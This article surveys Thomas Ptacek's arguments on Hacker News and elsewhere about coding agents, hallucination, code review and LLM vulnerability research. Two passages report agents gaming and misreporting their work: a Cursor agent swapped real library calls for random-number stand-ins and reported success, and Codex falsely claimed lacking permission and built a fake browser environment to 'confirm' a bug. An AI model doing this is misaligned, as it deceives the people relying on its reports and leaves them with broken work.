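# Thomas Ptacek's Hacker News arguments about what LLMs can and cannot do

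## Who is Thomas Ptacek, and where does he stand between AI hype and dismissal?

Thomas H. Ptacek is a computer-security researcher and software developer at Fly.io, a company that runs other people's programs on its servers. He posts as tptacek on the forum Hacker News, where he persistently defends large language models (LLMs) as tools for programmers. An LLM is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, including code, in response to a prompt. Ptacek's central claim is that LLMs already do useful work for experienced developers. He argues this against people he respects, some of whom think the technology is a fad, without adopting the predictions of machine superintelligence that often accompany enthusiasm for LLMs.

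Ptacek's background is in software and security. *Who posts on Hacker News?*, a directory of the forum's prolific contributors, lists him as a co-founder of Matasano, a Chicago security consultancy that became part of NCC Group in 2012. His own biography mentions work on intrusion detection (software that watches for signs of an attack) and two teaching projects. One is the Cryptopals Challenges, a set of exercises built on real flaws in cryptography. The other is Microcorruption, a hiring contest in which players exploit memory errors on a simplified processor. He says he has shipped software since the mid-1990s, in languages including C, Ruby, Python, Go and Rust.

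### The forum and the record

Hacker News is a forum owned by Y Combinator, a company that invests in startups. Users submit links, comment on them and vote. A user's "karma" is roughly the number of votes up minus the number of votes down. HN Leaders, a site that tracks the top accounts, ranked Ptacek's account, tptacek, first in June 2026 with 421,348 points, more than double the score of the account in fifth place. His biography jokes that if he split in two like a cell, the halves would be the forum's two highest-karma users. Because karma rewards long service and busy threads as well as good judgement, his score shows that people read him but is no evidence that he is right about LLMs.

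Comments on Hacker News form a tree, with each reply under the comment it answers, so a typical reply is two sentences long, addresses one person, and leaves out whatever that person already knows. In a discussion from about April 2025 that compared LLMs with higher-level programming languages, tptacek wrote only that an LLM's output is probabilistic and that the code a programmer commits or merges is not. Another user supplied the missing step: if LLMs really were a new kind of programming language, people would save the prompt and not the code. Tptacek's comment looks like a slogan when quoted alone. The tree also rewards sharp retorts. Dan Luu grants in *HN: the good parts* that many comments are gratuitously mean, though the essay on balance defends the site.

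That April comment is also where the confirmed record begins. Some copies of Hacker News threads omit usernames, and there is no confirmed comment by Ptacek on LLMs from 2023. Several of his fuller statements appeared outside the forum, and Willison, in *19 posts tagged "thomas-ptacek"*, keeps a dated list of many of them. (Simon Willison is a programmer whose weblog follows LLMs closely, and Ptacek reads it.) The main dates are these:

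- **About April 2025, Hacker News.** The comment on probabilistic output and merged code.
- **2 June 2025, Fly.io blog.** The essay "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts", with a very long Hacker News thread the same day.
- **November 2025, Fly.io blog.** "You Should Write An Agent", a programming tutorial with an argument inside it.
- **February to July 2026, several places.** Remarks and an article on security, including a forecast that agents will soon do much of the work of finding software flaws.
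- **September 2026.** "How To Write With An LLM", advice on using an LLM as a copyeditor.

### What a coding agent does

Much of the disagreement depends on the difference between asking a chatbot for code and running a coding agent. In a coding agent, ordinary software runs an LLM in a loop and lets it edit files, run commands and read the results.

In *You Should Write An Agent* (2025), Ptacek builds a small agent to show how simple one is. He starts with about fifteen lines of Python that imitate ChatGPT. The model stores nothing between calls, so the program keeps a list of everything the user and the model have written and sends the whole list each time, which creates the illusion of a conversation. He then adds a tool, the standard "ping" command, which checks whether a computer on the internet responds. The program now sends a description of the tool with each call. If the model replies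 with a request to use it, the program runs the command, adds the output to the list and calls the model again, until the requests stop. When Ptacek asked the model to describe the connection to Google, it requested pings of three different Google addresses, though his code didn't specify which addresses to try or how many.

Replacing ping with a compiler, a test suite and permission to edit files produces something close to a working coding agent. The difference between an agent and a chat window matters most for hallucination, which is invented output presented as fact, such as a call to a function that does not exist. Someone who pastes code from a chat window discovers the invention when the program breaks, while an agent can run the code, read the error and try again. Ptacek relies heavily on this when he answers complaints about hallucination. Agents are also limited by the context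 window, the maximum length of the list the program sends. Tool descriptions and command output both use up that space, and Ptacek writes that past some threshold the system gets "nondeterministically stupider".

### The June 2025 essay and its thread

Ptacek's *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2025) is a self-described provocation that is only about programming; he is inclined to believe the skeptics about art, music and prose. A skeptic here is someone who doubts that LLMs are useful for serious work, whatever they think of AI's dangers. Ptacek argues that anyone who last tried LLMs six months earlier, or who still pastes code out of a chat window, has not tried what serious users now do. He says that most code on most projects is tedious and that agents write tedious code without tiring. For him, this alone would make LLMs the second most important development of his career, even if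 all progress stopped that day. He holds programmers responsible for whatever they merge, so they must read it. He dismisses worries about craft because developers are paid to solve problems, about mediocre code because much code ought to be mediocre, and about copied code because no profession has shown more contempt for intellectual property than software development. He also accepts that LLMs may displace many developers, as software has displaced travel agents and record-store clerks.

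Willison (2025), in a post that shares the essay's title, counted 695 Hacker News comments in the first two hours. About a day later, frontpage, a site that mirrors the forum with usernames, showed 2,229 points. The first comment in its copy is from a user called sneak, who claimed to have gone from a "3-4x programmer" to a "9-15x" one. Others quickly mocked this. One user claimed to be a 500x programmer who has a second agent review the first one's code, and another added a third agent to check the second. Ptacek asked why anyone would do this instead of just reading the code. It is hard to tell whether he missed the joke or chose not to play along, but his question drew a serious objection from the user grey-area, who pointed out that reading code is more tedious than writing it. If agents are for tedious work, it is unclear why the human should keep that part.

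The essay's partial answer is that reading other people's code was always part of the job. That settles who is responsible, but it doesn't show that the arrangement saves time. In reply, sneak says that reading is harder than writing but faster, which is one person's report.

During the argument, Ptacek wrote in a comment, which Willison copied, that he was not necessarily trying to persuade people. He wanted "to disrupt a static, unproductive equilibrium of uninformed arguments" about how the technology works, and he thought the day's commentary had vindicated that premise. That test favors him, because he can count uninformed replies as proof of the problem and informed ones as proof that his approach is working. Still, the thread has at least one exchange of the kind he wanted. The user ryandrake complained that there was no room between "useless fad" and "more important than fire", having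 tried Copilot, an earlier code-completion tool, and found it "kind of neat-o". After being told that Copilot was a poor basis for judging, ryandrake asked how to try the current tools without spending the $600 that sneak had spent in a month, and then found a free trial. Other users also took middle positions. The user nico wrote that the gains on a larger project shrink to typing and quick lookups, "which are still really nice gains", and wvenable reported using AI for the straightforward parts in order to get to the hard ones.

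### Distance from both camps

Ptacek opens the essay with friends who see AI as the next craze like NFTs, the blockchain tokens traded as digital collectibles, and he calls their arguments unserious. In a Hacker News comment of October 2025, he again rejected the comparison with blockchain hype, but accepted that other people may find LLMs unworkable for their own problems. He makes a similar allowance in the essay for Rust programmers, because he thought LLMs handled Rust less well than Go, the language he mostly uses.

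Ptacek also differs from the enthusiasts, though his swearing makes this easier to miss. The essay opens by arguing that executives who mandate LLM use are following a bad strategy. Almost nothing his preferred model wrote went into his projects unedited, and no LLM had access to Fly.io's production systems. He says he is not a radical or a futurist, that he believes in "the haphazard perseverance of complex systems", and that he has no idea whether people will be better off after LLMs. In the November tutorial he writes of agents, "I like them, but I don't like-like them", and he was surprised more by how easy one was to build than by how powerful it was. He also writes that the skeptics could be right, though he thinks it unlikely. This concession is narrower than it sounds when quoted alone, because it appears beside a passage on whether startups or hobbyists will win the race to build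 agents that find security flaws.

Ptacek's 2026 writing advice is consistent with how he limited his case for LLMs to programming. Its first rule, as Willison (2026) quotes it, is "You may not use a single word an LLM suggests to you."

Ptacek's recorded position on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work, is "I don't give a shit." He reasons that tools either work or they don't, whatever the chief executive of a chip company says about them. His case would therefore stand even if someone showed that LLMs will never reach AGI. There is no confirmed comment from him on extinction risk. The closest thing is a joke in the tutorial about prompts that ask a model to promise never to harvest the iron in its user's blood for paperclips, an allusion to a thought experiment in which an AI with a trivial goal consumes everything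 in its way. The joke is about superstition in prompting and isn't evidence of his view of the danger.

### Ludicity's rebuttal

The most thorough reply to the essay came from the blogger Ludicity, who runs a software consultancy and had already written a well-known rant about AI. *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* begins by challenging the six-month rule. Ludicity asks why, if everyone who tried LLMs before the winter was using them wrongly, the enthusiasts sounded exactly the same back then: "Were those people nuts six months ago?" Ludicity accepts that skepticism could have been right one season and wrong the next, but wants to be shown this rather than told to discard past experience.

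This is a good objection to the tone of the debate but a weaker one to Ptacek's claim. He names a specific change, from pasting code to running agents that compile and test it, and a reader can check whether that change happened. But he does not measure how much the change is worth. Where a measurement would help most, he quotes an unnamed friend who is "sipping rocket fuel" and whose colleagues without AI seem to stand still, and vouches that the friend has no reason to lie. Ludicity answers that people also mislead themselves. After more than 150 long conversations with professionals in about a year, Ludicity could not name one person whose AI tools gave them that kind of lead. Programmers who used the tools gave mixed reports. One said an LLM fixed the biggest performance problem in an application after a couple of sentences of instruction, but also made "an insane decision about exceptions".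 Another watched an agent spend five hours failing to repair some unit tests. These are anecdotes too, but they are enough to show that the friend's experience was not the general one in mid-2025.

The two also disagree about hype. Ptacek wrote that AI was getting about as much attention as smartphones did in 2008, and that this seemed right. Ludicity, who hears from directors who can't fund a project unless they pretend it contains AI, sarcastically asks for directions to the magical plane where Ptacek lives. They disagree partly because Ptacek was complaining about the front page of Hacker News, while Ludicity is describing boardrooms. But Ludicity has the stronger argument on a related point, because Ptacek calls the mandates bad strategy and then says he gets where the executives are coming from, without ever explaining what excuses them.

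Ludicity's ethical criticism is sound. Ptacek's essay answers the licensing complaint with what amounts to a charge of hypocrisy, but the fact that many developers pirate television does not make it acceptable for large companies to profit from other people's code. Ludicity also finds it odd to defer to skeptics in the arts while doubting them in software, because Ludicity thinks LLMs write prose more safely than they write programs.

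Despite the abuse, Ludicity and Ptacek agree on a good deal. Ludicity accepts that LLMs help with a "non-trivial subset" of tedious problems, and recognises Ptacek's story of a model taking seconds to spot the corrupted disk metadata behind a months-long fault. Like Ptacek, Ludicity cringes at the phrase "stochastic parrot", the 2021 metaphor for a model that imitates text without understanding it. There is no confirmed reply from Ptacek. His November tutorial partly provides the demonstration Ludicity wanted, because anyone can run the code, but it only shows that an agent works and doesn't establish how much time an agent saves.

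### Commercial interest

Ptacek has said that he does not work for an AI company, and Fly.io's business is hosting. But the company stands to gain if programmers hand more of their work to coding agents, because that would enlarge the market for one of its products. In January 2026 it launched Sprites, a service that rents out sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a program can run without endangering anything outside. Willison describes safe environments for coding agents as one of the product's two main uses, and Ptacek wrote the article explaining how it works internally.

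The essay came out on the company's blog seven months before the launch and does not mention any interest of this kind. Ptacek was more forthcoming in 2022, when he praised the database SQLite and added that Fly.io had an "ulterior motive" and was "not disinterested". The same caveat applies to his case for agents, and it is a reason to want evidence from people who sell nothing to agent users. But Fly.io's interest hardly explains why he would tell executives to stop mandating LLMs, or teach his readers to build their own agent and invite them to hate it afterwards.

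## How does Ptacek answer the objection that LLMs hallucinate, and which failures does he concede?

Ptacek's main answer to complaints about hallucination is the agent loop, in which an invented function produces an error that the model can correct. He made this argument on Hacker News in May 2025. It goes further than an older defence of LLMs, which doesn't depend on agents and says that people should use the output as a guide to something they can check and expect some of it to be wrong.

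### A guide to the real code

A good example of the older defence is a Hacker News comment about reading the Linux kernel's source code, the core of the operating system. It apparently dates from August 2024 and probably answers Carlini's *How I Use AI*, which divides his uses of LLMs into learning new things and automating boring tasks. The comment sounds like Ptacek, but it circulates without a username, and no copy with names confirms that he wrote it.

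The commenter is a C programmer who could work through kernel code unaided, with some effort. Instead, they pick a function, ask GPT-4 what it does and which part of the kernel it belongs to, and then ask for a small program that exercises that part. They assume that GPT-4 invents things all the time, but they don't worry about it because they use the answers only as study notes and treat the kernel code as the authority.

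In a follow-up, apparently the same person judges the model by expected value, meaning it has to be right often enough to make asking worthwhile. For example, if asking and checking take two minutes and a right answer saves twenty, asking saves time on average when more than one answer in ten is right.

That calculation holds only if the reader recognises the wrong answers. Another user in the same discussion had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to compare Newton's notation for derivatives with Lagrange's. The explanation was excellent, except that every example of "Lagrange" notation was Leibniz's. The user caught the mistake because they already knew the difference, but a beginner might have learned the wrong name.

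In the follow-up, the commenter also conceded that GPT-4 was consistently good on the kernel but less good on other large open-source projects, and attributed the difference to the huge written record of kernel development.

### The agent loop

On 5 May 2025, Hacker News users discussed *As an experienced LLM user, I don't use generative LLMs often* (2025), an essay by a BuzzFeed employee who posts as minimaxir. In it, minimaxir complains that LLMs invent functions for polars, a fairly new Python library for working with tables, by treating it like pandas, the older standard. Minimaxir had grown annoyed at checking the documentation each time. Ptacek replied that "coding agents solve the core problem he just described".

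Suppose a programmer wants a polars table sorted by date. The loop would go like this:

1. The model writes a call to `sort_values`, which is the pandas name for the operation. The polars name is `sort`.
2. The agent's software runs the script. Python stops at that line and reports that the table has no attribute `sort_values`.
3. The software sends the error message back to the model along with everything that came before.
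4. The model writes `sort` instead, and the software runs the script again.

The programmer may see only the final version. In Ptacek's words, "You don't even notice it's happening unless you're watching very carefully."

Ptacek had described the failure in step 2 as a program that doesn't compile, and several users objected that Python doesn't work that way. As dragonwriter explained in minimaxir's thread, Python translates a program into an intermediate form before running it, but looks up a function's name only when it reaches the call. So if the invented call is in a branch that handles some rare error, and the agent's test run never takes that branch, nothing fails and the loop misses the mistake. A Go compiler rejects an unknown function wherever it appears. Python programmers can get part of that protection from tools that inspect code without running it, which Ptacek mentioned later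 in the thread, but his argument was stronger for Go than for the Python example he was answering.

The loop does work as he described. In a November 2025 exchange around a comment by m00dy, one user reported that an agent's first attempt at a Rust program took the right approach but had some type errors. The agent worked through about six rounds of compiler errors and produced about 500 lines of working code in ten minutes. The user, who was fairly new to Rust, estimated that this was 25 times their own pace.

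### When the model cannot find the fix

The first objection in the May thread came from darepublic, who had been doing the agent's job by hand, pasting code into an interpreter and errors back into the chat, and questioned why anyone would automate it. Past a certain point, the suggestions stopped improving. For a connector between Kafka and MQTT, two systems for passing messages between programs, OpenAI's o1 invented the settings for one feature and kept recommending them after darepublic pointed out that the documentation contradicted them. When darepublic said the code wouldn't compile, o1 suggested that a spelling mistake was the cause.

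Other users in minimaxir's thread offered workarounds. One, diggan, never corrects a bad answer but improves the original prompt and starts again, because every model seems to degrade after the first reply. Another suggested letting the agent fetch the documentation. Willison, posting as simonw, had recently asked an OpenAI model to find out which new JavaScript library Google recommended, read enough of its documentation, and port some code to it. The model succeeded. The most useful reply came from cma, who asked whether darepublic would rather discover a dead end after three minutes with an agent or after forty minutes of pasting. On that view, the agent may know no more than the chatbot, but it wastes less time when it fails.

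The user stefan_ doubted even that, calling the agent loop "more of a fantasy" and recalling someone's comparison of it to a lawnmower that runs over the flower bed at the first hiccup. stefan_ reported that Claude 3.5 had kept writing code for version 8 of TensorRT, a library for running neural networks, even when given the documentation for version 10.

Ptacek answered that he worked with agents daily, and that they compile and check their code and notice when they have invented an interface. He added that anyone who has used ChatGPT knows that pasting an error back into the chat will "often (maybe even usually)" produce a suitable fix, so he couldn't see how anyone expected to convince LLM users that this doesn't work. The commenter stefan_ objected that Ptacek had switched from correcting a hallucination to solving a pasted error, which are "very different things!"

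The charge is about half right. Ptacek first said that agents solve the problem of invented functions. When challenged, he defended only the claim that agents *notice* them, and supported the rest with a looser claim about errors in general. Noticing an error isn't always enough to solve it, because a compiler can reject an outdated interface every time without providing the new one. However, stefan_ had already changed the example from a function that never existed to an interface that had changed.

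Then stefan_ tried again, with Claude 3.7 in the code editor Cursor, and posted the result. The task was to write a small C++ program that would load a neural network, run it 100 times and report the speed. The first build failed because the agent had used the old interface, which it fixed by itself. Linking, the stage that joins a program to the libraries it needs, then failed because the agent had overwritten library paths that were already correct. It wrote several new build scripts, but none of them worked. Finally it replaced the TensorRT calls with stand-ins that produced random numbers, ran this "benchmark" without errors, reported success and updated the project's documentation.

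This test supports Ptacek on the narrow point, because the loop repaired the outdated interface. It also provides the best objection to his argument in the thread, because the agent was working towards a program that builds and runs, and one that prints random numbers would meet that goal.

Ptacek replied that people who judge LLMs for programming should have experience with a coding agent, and that he found it "really weird" to see agents treated as an extra. But stefan_ had just described using one. Another user, mountainriver, suggested that LLMs were not yet good at deep problems in machine learning. That is a weak answer, because stefan_'s agent had failed at linking a C++ program, which is not a deep machine learning problem.

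Four days before the thread, *When LLMs dont work for coding a more realistic use case* (2025) described a similar problem with Zig, a much less common programming language. The agent, Aider, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data apparently included little Zig, much of it obsolete. An agent can use the compiler to find such mistakes, but it has to get the correction from somewhere else, such as documentation or the programmer.

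### Code that runs and is wrong

Another user in minimaxir's thread, usrbinbash, called invented functions "the simplest, and most benign case". usrbinbash was more worried about code that compiles but contains a logical error or a security hole, runs slowly, or leaves out something the user asked for. Having the model write tests wouldn't help, usrbinbash argued, because anyone who can't trust its code has no reason to trust its tests. Whoever is on duty in the data centre at three in the morning would be left to find the mistake. Ptacek did not reply to this comment.

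Suppose the programmer in the polars example asks for the average amount spent per customer, and the model calculates the average amount per sale. Both calculations use real functions, so the script runs, prints a plausible number, and the loop ends. A test would catch the mistake only if someone had already worked out the right answer for a small table. Security flaws are often harder still to catch. For example, a web page that shows any order to anyone who types in its number will pass every test in which customers look up their own orders.

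The essay under discussion may contain an example of its own, in code that a compiler would accept. A user called Snuggly73 noticed that Claude had "improved" some of the essay's sample code by making its database safe for multiple threads, and had then put a lock around every database operation anyway.

Two months earlier, Willison (2025) had made both parts of the argument in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*. He agrees with Ptacek that running the code exposes invented methods at once. But he thinks the real risk is mistakes that the compiler or interpreter doesn't catch, which he says happen all the time. Sensible variable names and convincing comments make them easier to miss. He recommends using the program by hand, because neither careful review nor a full set of automated tests can prove that it does the right thing.

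An incident from 2025 shows why he insists on this. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu recounts that OpenAI's agent Codex was supposed to find the change that had introduced a user interface bug. After a few impossible answers, it named a plausible change and reported a test that confirmed it. Luu asked for a video from the real application. The agent falsely replied that it lacked permission and offered a video from a browser test instead, in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu felt something was wrong and tried to reproduce the bug by hand. The agent had built an artificial browser environment to produce the failure. Luu responded to the incident by using agents much more.

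Luu's account also includes more recent evidence on usrbinbash's doubt about tests. Engineers who care about testing rate the tests that LLMs write by default as somewhere between worthless and marginally useful. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, describes them as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review." As of June 2026, Luu found much the same with fuzzers, which feed software random inputs until something breaks. On most projects, an LLM-written fuzzer found real and often serious bugs within minutes but missed basic cases that a hasty human would have covered. So usrbinbash was right to distrust the tests but went too far in saying that they won't catch the errors, because they catch some, and more when the programmer says in detail what to vary.

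### What Ptacek concedes

Ptacek's concessions are mostly practical. In the May 2025 thread under minimaxir's essay, he agreed that agents "can spin out". When one does, he rejects its work and revises the prompt, or takes over and fills in some of the structure of the problem himself. Filling in the structure is the closest he comes to a concession about design, because he is taking the shape of the solution back from the agent.

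In the same thread, Ptacek wrote that using agents well is a skill in which he was "not yet expert". But he used this to explain away other people's failures. He was frustrated with people who haven't refined the skill either but conclude that the tool has no benefit, and he told them they were "mostly just not holding it right". If every failure counts as bad technique, no failure can be evidence against the tool. His own experience is a better guide here. Agents went astray for him too, and he kept using them because he lost little by throwing away a bad attempt. The user zoogeny put the loss from a looping agent at five minutes at most, a couple of times a week.

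Ptacek made his later concessions outside Hacker News. In June 2025 he acknowledged weaker results in Rust and the need for heavy editing. In November 2025 he acknowledged the drawbacks of a crowded context window, and in September 2026 he ruled out using a model's wording in prose.

Ptacek's June 2025 remark about Rust seems at first to conflict with his argument, which implies that an agent should do especially well in Rust because the compiler is unusually strict. In January 2026 drrotmos, another Hacker News user, explained why the results are mixed. The strict checks let an agent verify more of its work than it could in many other languages. But the models were still somewhat weak on lifetimes, the rules by which Rust tracks how long a piece of data stays valid, and Rust's libraries change so often that much of the training data is obsolete. The models had improved on lifetimes by then,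 so Ptacek's caveat may already have been going out of date.

### Does reading the code help?

Ptacek's final safeguard is the programmer, who should read the code before merging it. In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph Lefkowitz, an open-source developer and a reluctant but staunch critic of LLMs, doubts that this catches bugs. Humans are bad at finding bugs by reading, because they overlook bugs they aren't looking for, stop seeing ones that keep recurring, and get tired. Glyph cites research suggesting that people can't concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time, which is less than the Rust agent wrote in ten minutes. Reviewing a colleague's code is still worthwhile, because it teaches newcomers how a team works, brings in fresh ideas, and lets the reviewer learn the colleague's weak spots. Little of this applies to an LLM, which makes beginners' mistakes alongside sophisticated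 ones and doesn't retain corrections beyond its context window.

This is a serious problem for Ptacek if reading is supposed to catch what the loop misses, because being responsible for a bug doesn't help anyone see it. Glyph is a firm critic of LLMs, but his remedy is close to Ptacek's own mechanism. He says anyone who must use an LLM should write an automatic check for each kind of error they notice, and make the agent's loop fail when the check does. Glyph wants the loop to include far more than a compiler, though.

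Luu goes further and is comfortable shipping code that no human has reviewed. The precedent is Centaur, a small processor maker where Luu worked until 2013. Its engineers didn't review code by default. About 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu says the method has since worked on every kind of software that people said it wouldn't suit. But the method depends on good tests, which LLMs were still poor at writing in June 2026. Luu also hadn't found a way to keep such a system improving without outside feedback, from people or from software already in use. Luu warns that when agents make hundreds of changes a day, anything the tests don't protect will quickly get worse.

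A program can pass all its tests while becoming unmaintainable. pornel, writing on Hacker News in early 2026, complained that agents respond to every difficulty by adding code, working around poor early decisions instead of undoing them and writing ten bespoke tests for each reported bug. *Some thoughts on LLM coding* describes a web application in which every function made sense alone, but the model had arranged nearly the same steps differently each time. The code was hard to follow, and its owner began to depend on the LLM to change anything. Someone has to read the code to discover this kind of problem, so Ptacek's advice holds up better as a way to protect a design than as a way to find bugs.

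How much to read then depends on what the code is for. ezyang (2026) objects to treating review as all or nothing. He argues that when the stakes are high, the code should be indistinguishable from what the programmer would have written unaided, so that the LLM has only saved typing. Other code needs less review, and some ways of evaluating it don't involve reading it. *Thoughts on starting new projects with LLM agents* describes reviewing almost every line of a project meant to last, often through several rounds of revision. Ptacek said he worked in roughly the same way in June 2025. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure in a randomized controlled trial whether the time this takes uses up all the time the agent saved.

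## Does it matter whether LLMs only match patterns?

The agent loop and the human reviewer both evaluate a model by its output. Some skeptics object to how the model produces that output, and usually call it a "stochastic parrot". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and a fourth author credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", introduced the phrase. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper defines a language model, in a passage Hidde quotes in *artificial nor intelligent*, as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, following the probabilities with which those forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". It also explains that the result seems meaningful because people bring their own command of language to whatever they read.

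The "stochastic parrot" metaphor is about producing probable text, not copying whole texts. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes one of the paper's authors, who explains that a model learns which pieces of text tend to occur together and then produces short spans that are probable in context. *In defense of stochastic parrots* defends the phrase as an accurate account of how LLMs work. People who use the phrase to dismiss LLMs add that the models merely do this. In April 2025, parpfish observed on Hacker News that people who call a model a stochastic parrot usually imply that humans are much more than that, which parpfish thinks nobody has proved. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once joked "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u" to make the same point.

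You can't tell from that reply what a model can do, because the phrase covers at least seven different claims, by the count in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*. Evidence against one of them may not affect the others.

Ptacek plainly dislikes the phrase, but he doesn't argue against it in any confirmed Hacker News comment. His 2026 argument about computer security is the most relevant, because he accepts that much security work is pattern matching and counts this in the models' favor.

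### Why vulnerability research suits LLMs

Vulnerability research means finding software flaws that an attacker could use. Ptacek's fullest statement on it is the essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, published on 30 March 2026. (The essay is in the first person, but Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition*, credits it to Thomas and Erin Ptacek.) Ptacek predicted that within months a substantial amount of high-impact research, maybe most of it, would consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking for "zero days", flaws the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

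His argument starts with what a model learns in training. Programmers repeatedly make the same kinds of mistake, such as using memory after freeing it or treating one type of data as another. Researchers have documented these "bug classes" in public, so they appear in the training data. That data also includes enormous amounts of open-source code, so a model starts with some information about how the parts of a large program connect. People acquire this knowledge slowly. Ptacek recalls elite researchers studying the internals of font-rendering software, which interested them only because it handles data that strangers control.

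The next step is search. A suspicious piece of code is harmless if no outsider's input can reach it, so the researcher has to trace input through the program to see whether it could arrive there in a damaging form. There may be thousands of paths to try, and an agent can keep trying them when a person might get bored.

Finally, the result can be tested. Someone who thinks they have found a flaw tries to trigger it, and the attempt either works or fails.

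Ptacek learned how this works in practice from Nicholas Carlini, who works on the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. Carlini's script gives Claude the same short request once for each source file in a project, naming that file as the place to start. A second run tries to confirm each report. Ptacek puts the procedure's success rate at almost 100%, though he doesn't say how many reports the second run rejects.

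Randomness, the "stochastic" part of the insult, is useful here. If a single run has a 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw, a hundred independent runs have about an 87% chance of catching it at least once, because 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. Real runs tend to resemble one another, so the gain is smaller, and changing the starting file is one way to make them differ. False alarms also accumulate, which is why the method needs its second step.

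Ptacek had expected something more elaborate than Carlini's script, with agents operating fuzzers and other specialised tools. He saw the script's simplicity as an example of the "Bitter Lesson", the claim in Richard Sutton's 2019 essay that more data and computing power have repeatedly beaten human expertise in AI research. An old friend at a large software vendor disagreed and still expected people with good analysis tools to have the advantage. Ptacek wrote that he would be happy to be wrong, because the tools are the part he enjoys.

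### The 500 flaws

Most of the essay's evidence came from an announcement eight weeks earlier. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days in open-source software. Anthropic gave the model debuggers, fuzzers and an isolated computer, but no special instructions. Anthropic wrote that its own researchers had validated each of the first findings and written the patches by hand, and that it had brought in outside researchers as the number grew. A user copied this passage into the Hacker News thread *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days* (2026).

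Many users were unimpressed. In another thread, *Opus 4.6 uncovers 500 zero-day flaws in open-source code* (2026), _tk_ pointed out that Anthropic had described only three examples, which it could have cherry-picked. Topfi would have preferred a detailed paper on five or ten flaws, with the responses of the affected projects. emp17344 wrote, "This is an ad". Others brought up curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had just stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of false reports.

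In his one confirmed comment in that thread, dated 6 February, Ptacek says only that Carlini co-wrote Anthropic's post and had written much of Microcorruption, the hacking contest, including "most of the interesting levels". In other remarks, which Willison (2026) copied two days later, Ptacek complained that "people on the orange site [Hacker News] are laughing at this", while the vulnerability researchers he talked to were not. He said vulnerability research might be the software engineering problem best suited to LLMs. He also asked why anyone would suspect fakery when the labs are so rich and "money buys vuln research outcomes".

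Carlini's reputation is a reason to take the report seriously, but it can't replace a list of the flaws. The argument from money is worse, because a company with enough money to find 500 flaws could also exaggerate, and it has a model to sell. A user called samfundev gave a better reply by finding patches for what appeared to be the three published examples. That left nearly 500 flaws unaccounted for, but it showed that the announcement had some basis.

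Ptacek gave a much stronger answer around April 30, after adrian_b argued on Hacker News that a request like "find me zero days" could not have worked. Anthropic's report on a newer model, Mythos, described many runs on each file with increasingly specific prompts. Ptacek replied that half the vulnerability researchers who heard Carlini talk about the method had reproduced the results, that he had too, and that a firm called Calif had done it "like 10 times now". Reproduction by people outside Anthropic is far better evidence that the method works than anyone's reputation. Ptacek agreed that the model has to run many times, so adrian_b was right that the essay's most quotable sentence makes the job sound easier than it is, though the essay later describes the loop.

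People still had to check the results. In April, mtlynch explained that Carlini had produced hundreds of crashes in the Linux kernel but had confirmed only five as real flaws because he had no time to go through the rest.

### Known patterns, new flaws

The parrot objection came up again, in a more technical form, in the essay's Hacker News thread, *Vulnerability research is cooked* (2026). A user, m132, noticed that in every case documented in Anthropic's write-up, the model's analysis of the code had failed, and the model had then succeeded by looking for patterns taken from the project's past fixes or from well-known pitfalls of the language. To m132, this was rescanning for "prior art", a somewhat more automated version of what companies already do.

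Anthropic's description partly supports this. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company lists searching for bugs similar to ones already fixed and spotting patterns that tend to cause trouble, but also understanding a piece of logic well enough to know which input would break it. Some of these projects had also been running fuzzers for years, using millions of hours of processor time, without finding flaws that had been there for decades. This raises the question of why nobody had found the flaws earlier if the patterns were so familiar.

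Ptacek reports a version of the same objection from "the smartest vulnerability researcher I know", who expects agents to find exploitable flaws in everything, but as variations on documented themes. Much technique has never been written down, the researcher argues, and models may not be able to reinvent it. Ptacek answers that most of the work isn't new science anyway. In his fifteen years of being paid to find flaws, "the most impactful findings tended to be the boring ones". m132 largely agrees with him on this, but they disagree about how much of the profession is left once the boring findings are gone, and m132 thinks that what remains will be more interesting.

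How far this undermines the parrot metaphor depends on the claim someone makes with it. If the claim is that a model can only repeat what it has already seen, the confirmed flaws refute it. Nobody had reported them, so the model had no finding to copy, even when the type of mistake was old. The 2021 paper's point about generous readers doesn't support this claim either, since a reader's command of language can't make a program crash. But if the claim is that a model has no access to meaning or intention, the flaws settle very little. A computer ran the test and determined the result, and perhaps a system could pass such tests by manipulating symbols that mean nothing to it. Bender and her colleagues were writing about natural language, where no machine can run a sentence to check whether the speaker meant it.

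The result also gives only limited support to Ptacek's wider case for coding agents. A working demonstration of a flaw is what the researcher was looking for, but a program that runs may still calculate the wrong average. The user anematode drew this distinction in the same thread, and expected agents to replace human vulnerability researchers well before software engineers because software engineering is "a lot more squishy". Even in security, a thousand failed attempts to find a flaw don't prove that a program is safe.

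When Ptacek wrote, it was still unclear whether models could go beyond documented techniques. In April 2026, LWN (2026), a news site about Linux and free software, carried a statement about Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The statement's writers, who said they had years of experience studying the best researchers' work, had found "no category or complexity of vulnerability" that people could find and the model couldn't. This claim goes well beyond what Ptacek's friend would concede.

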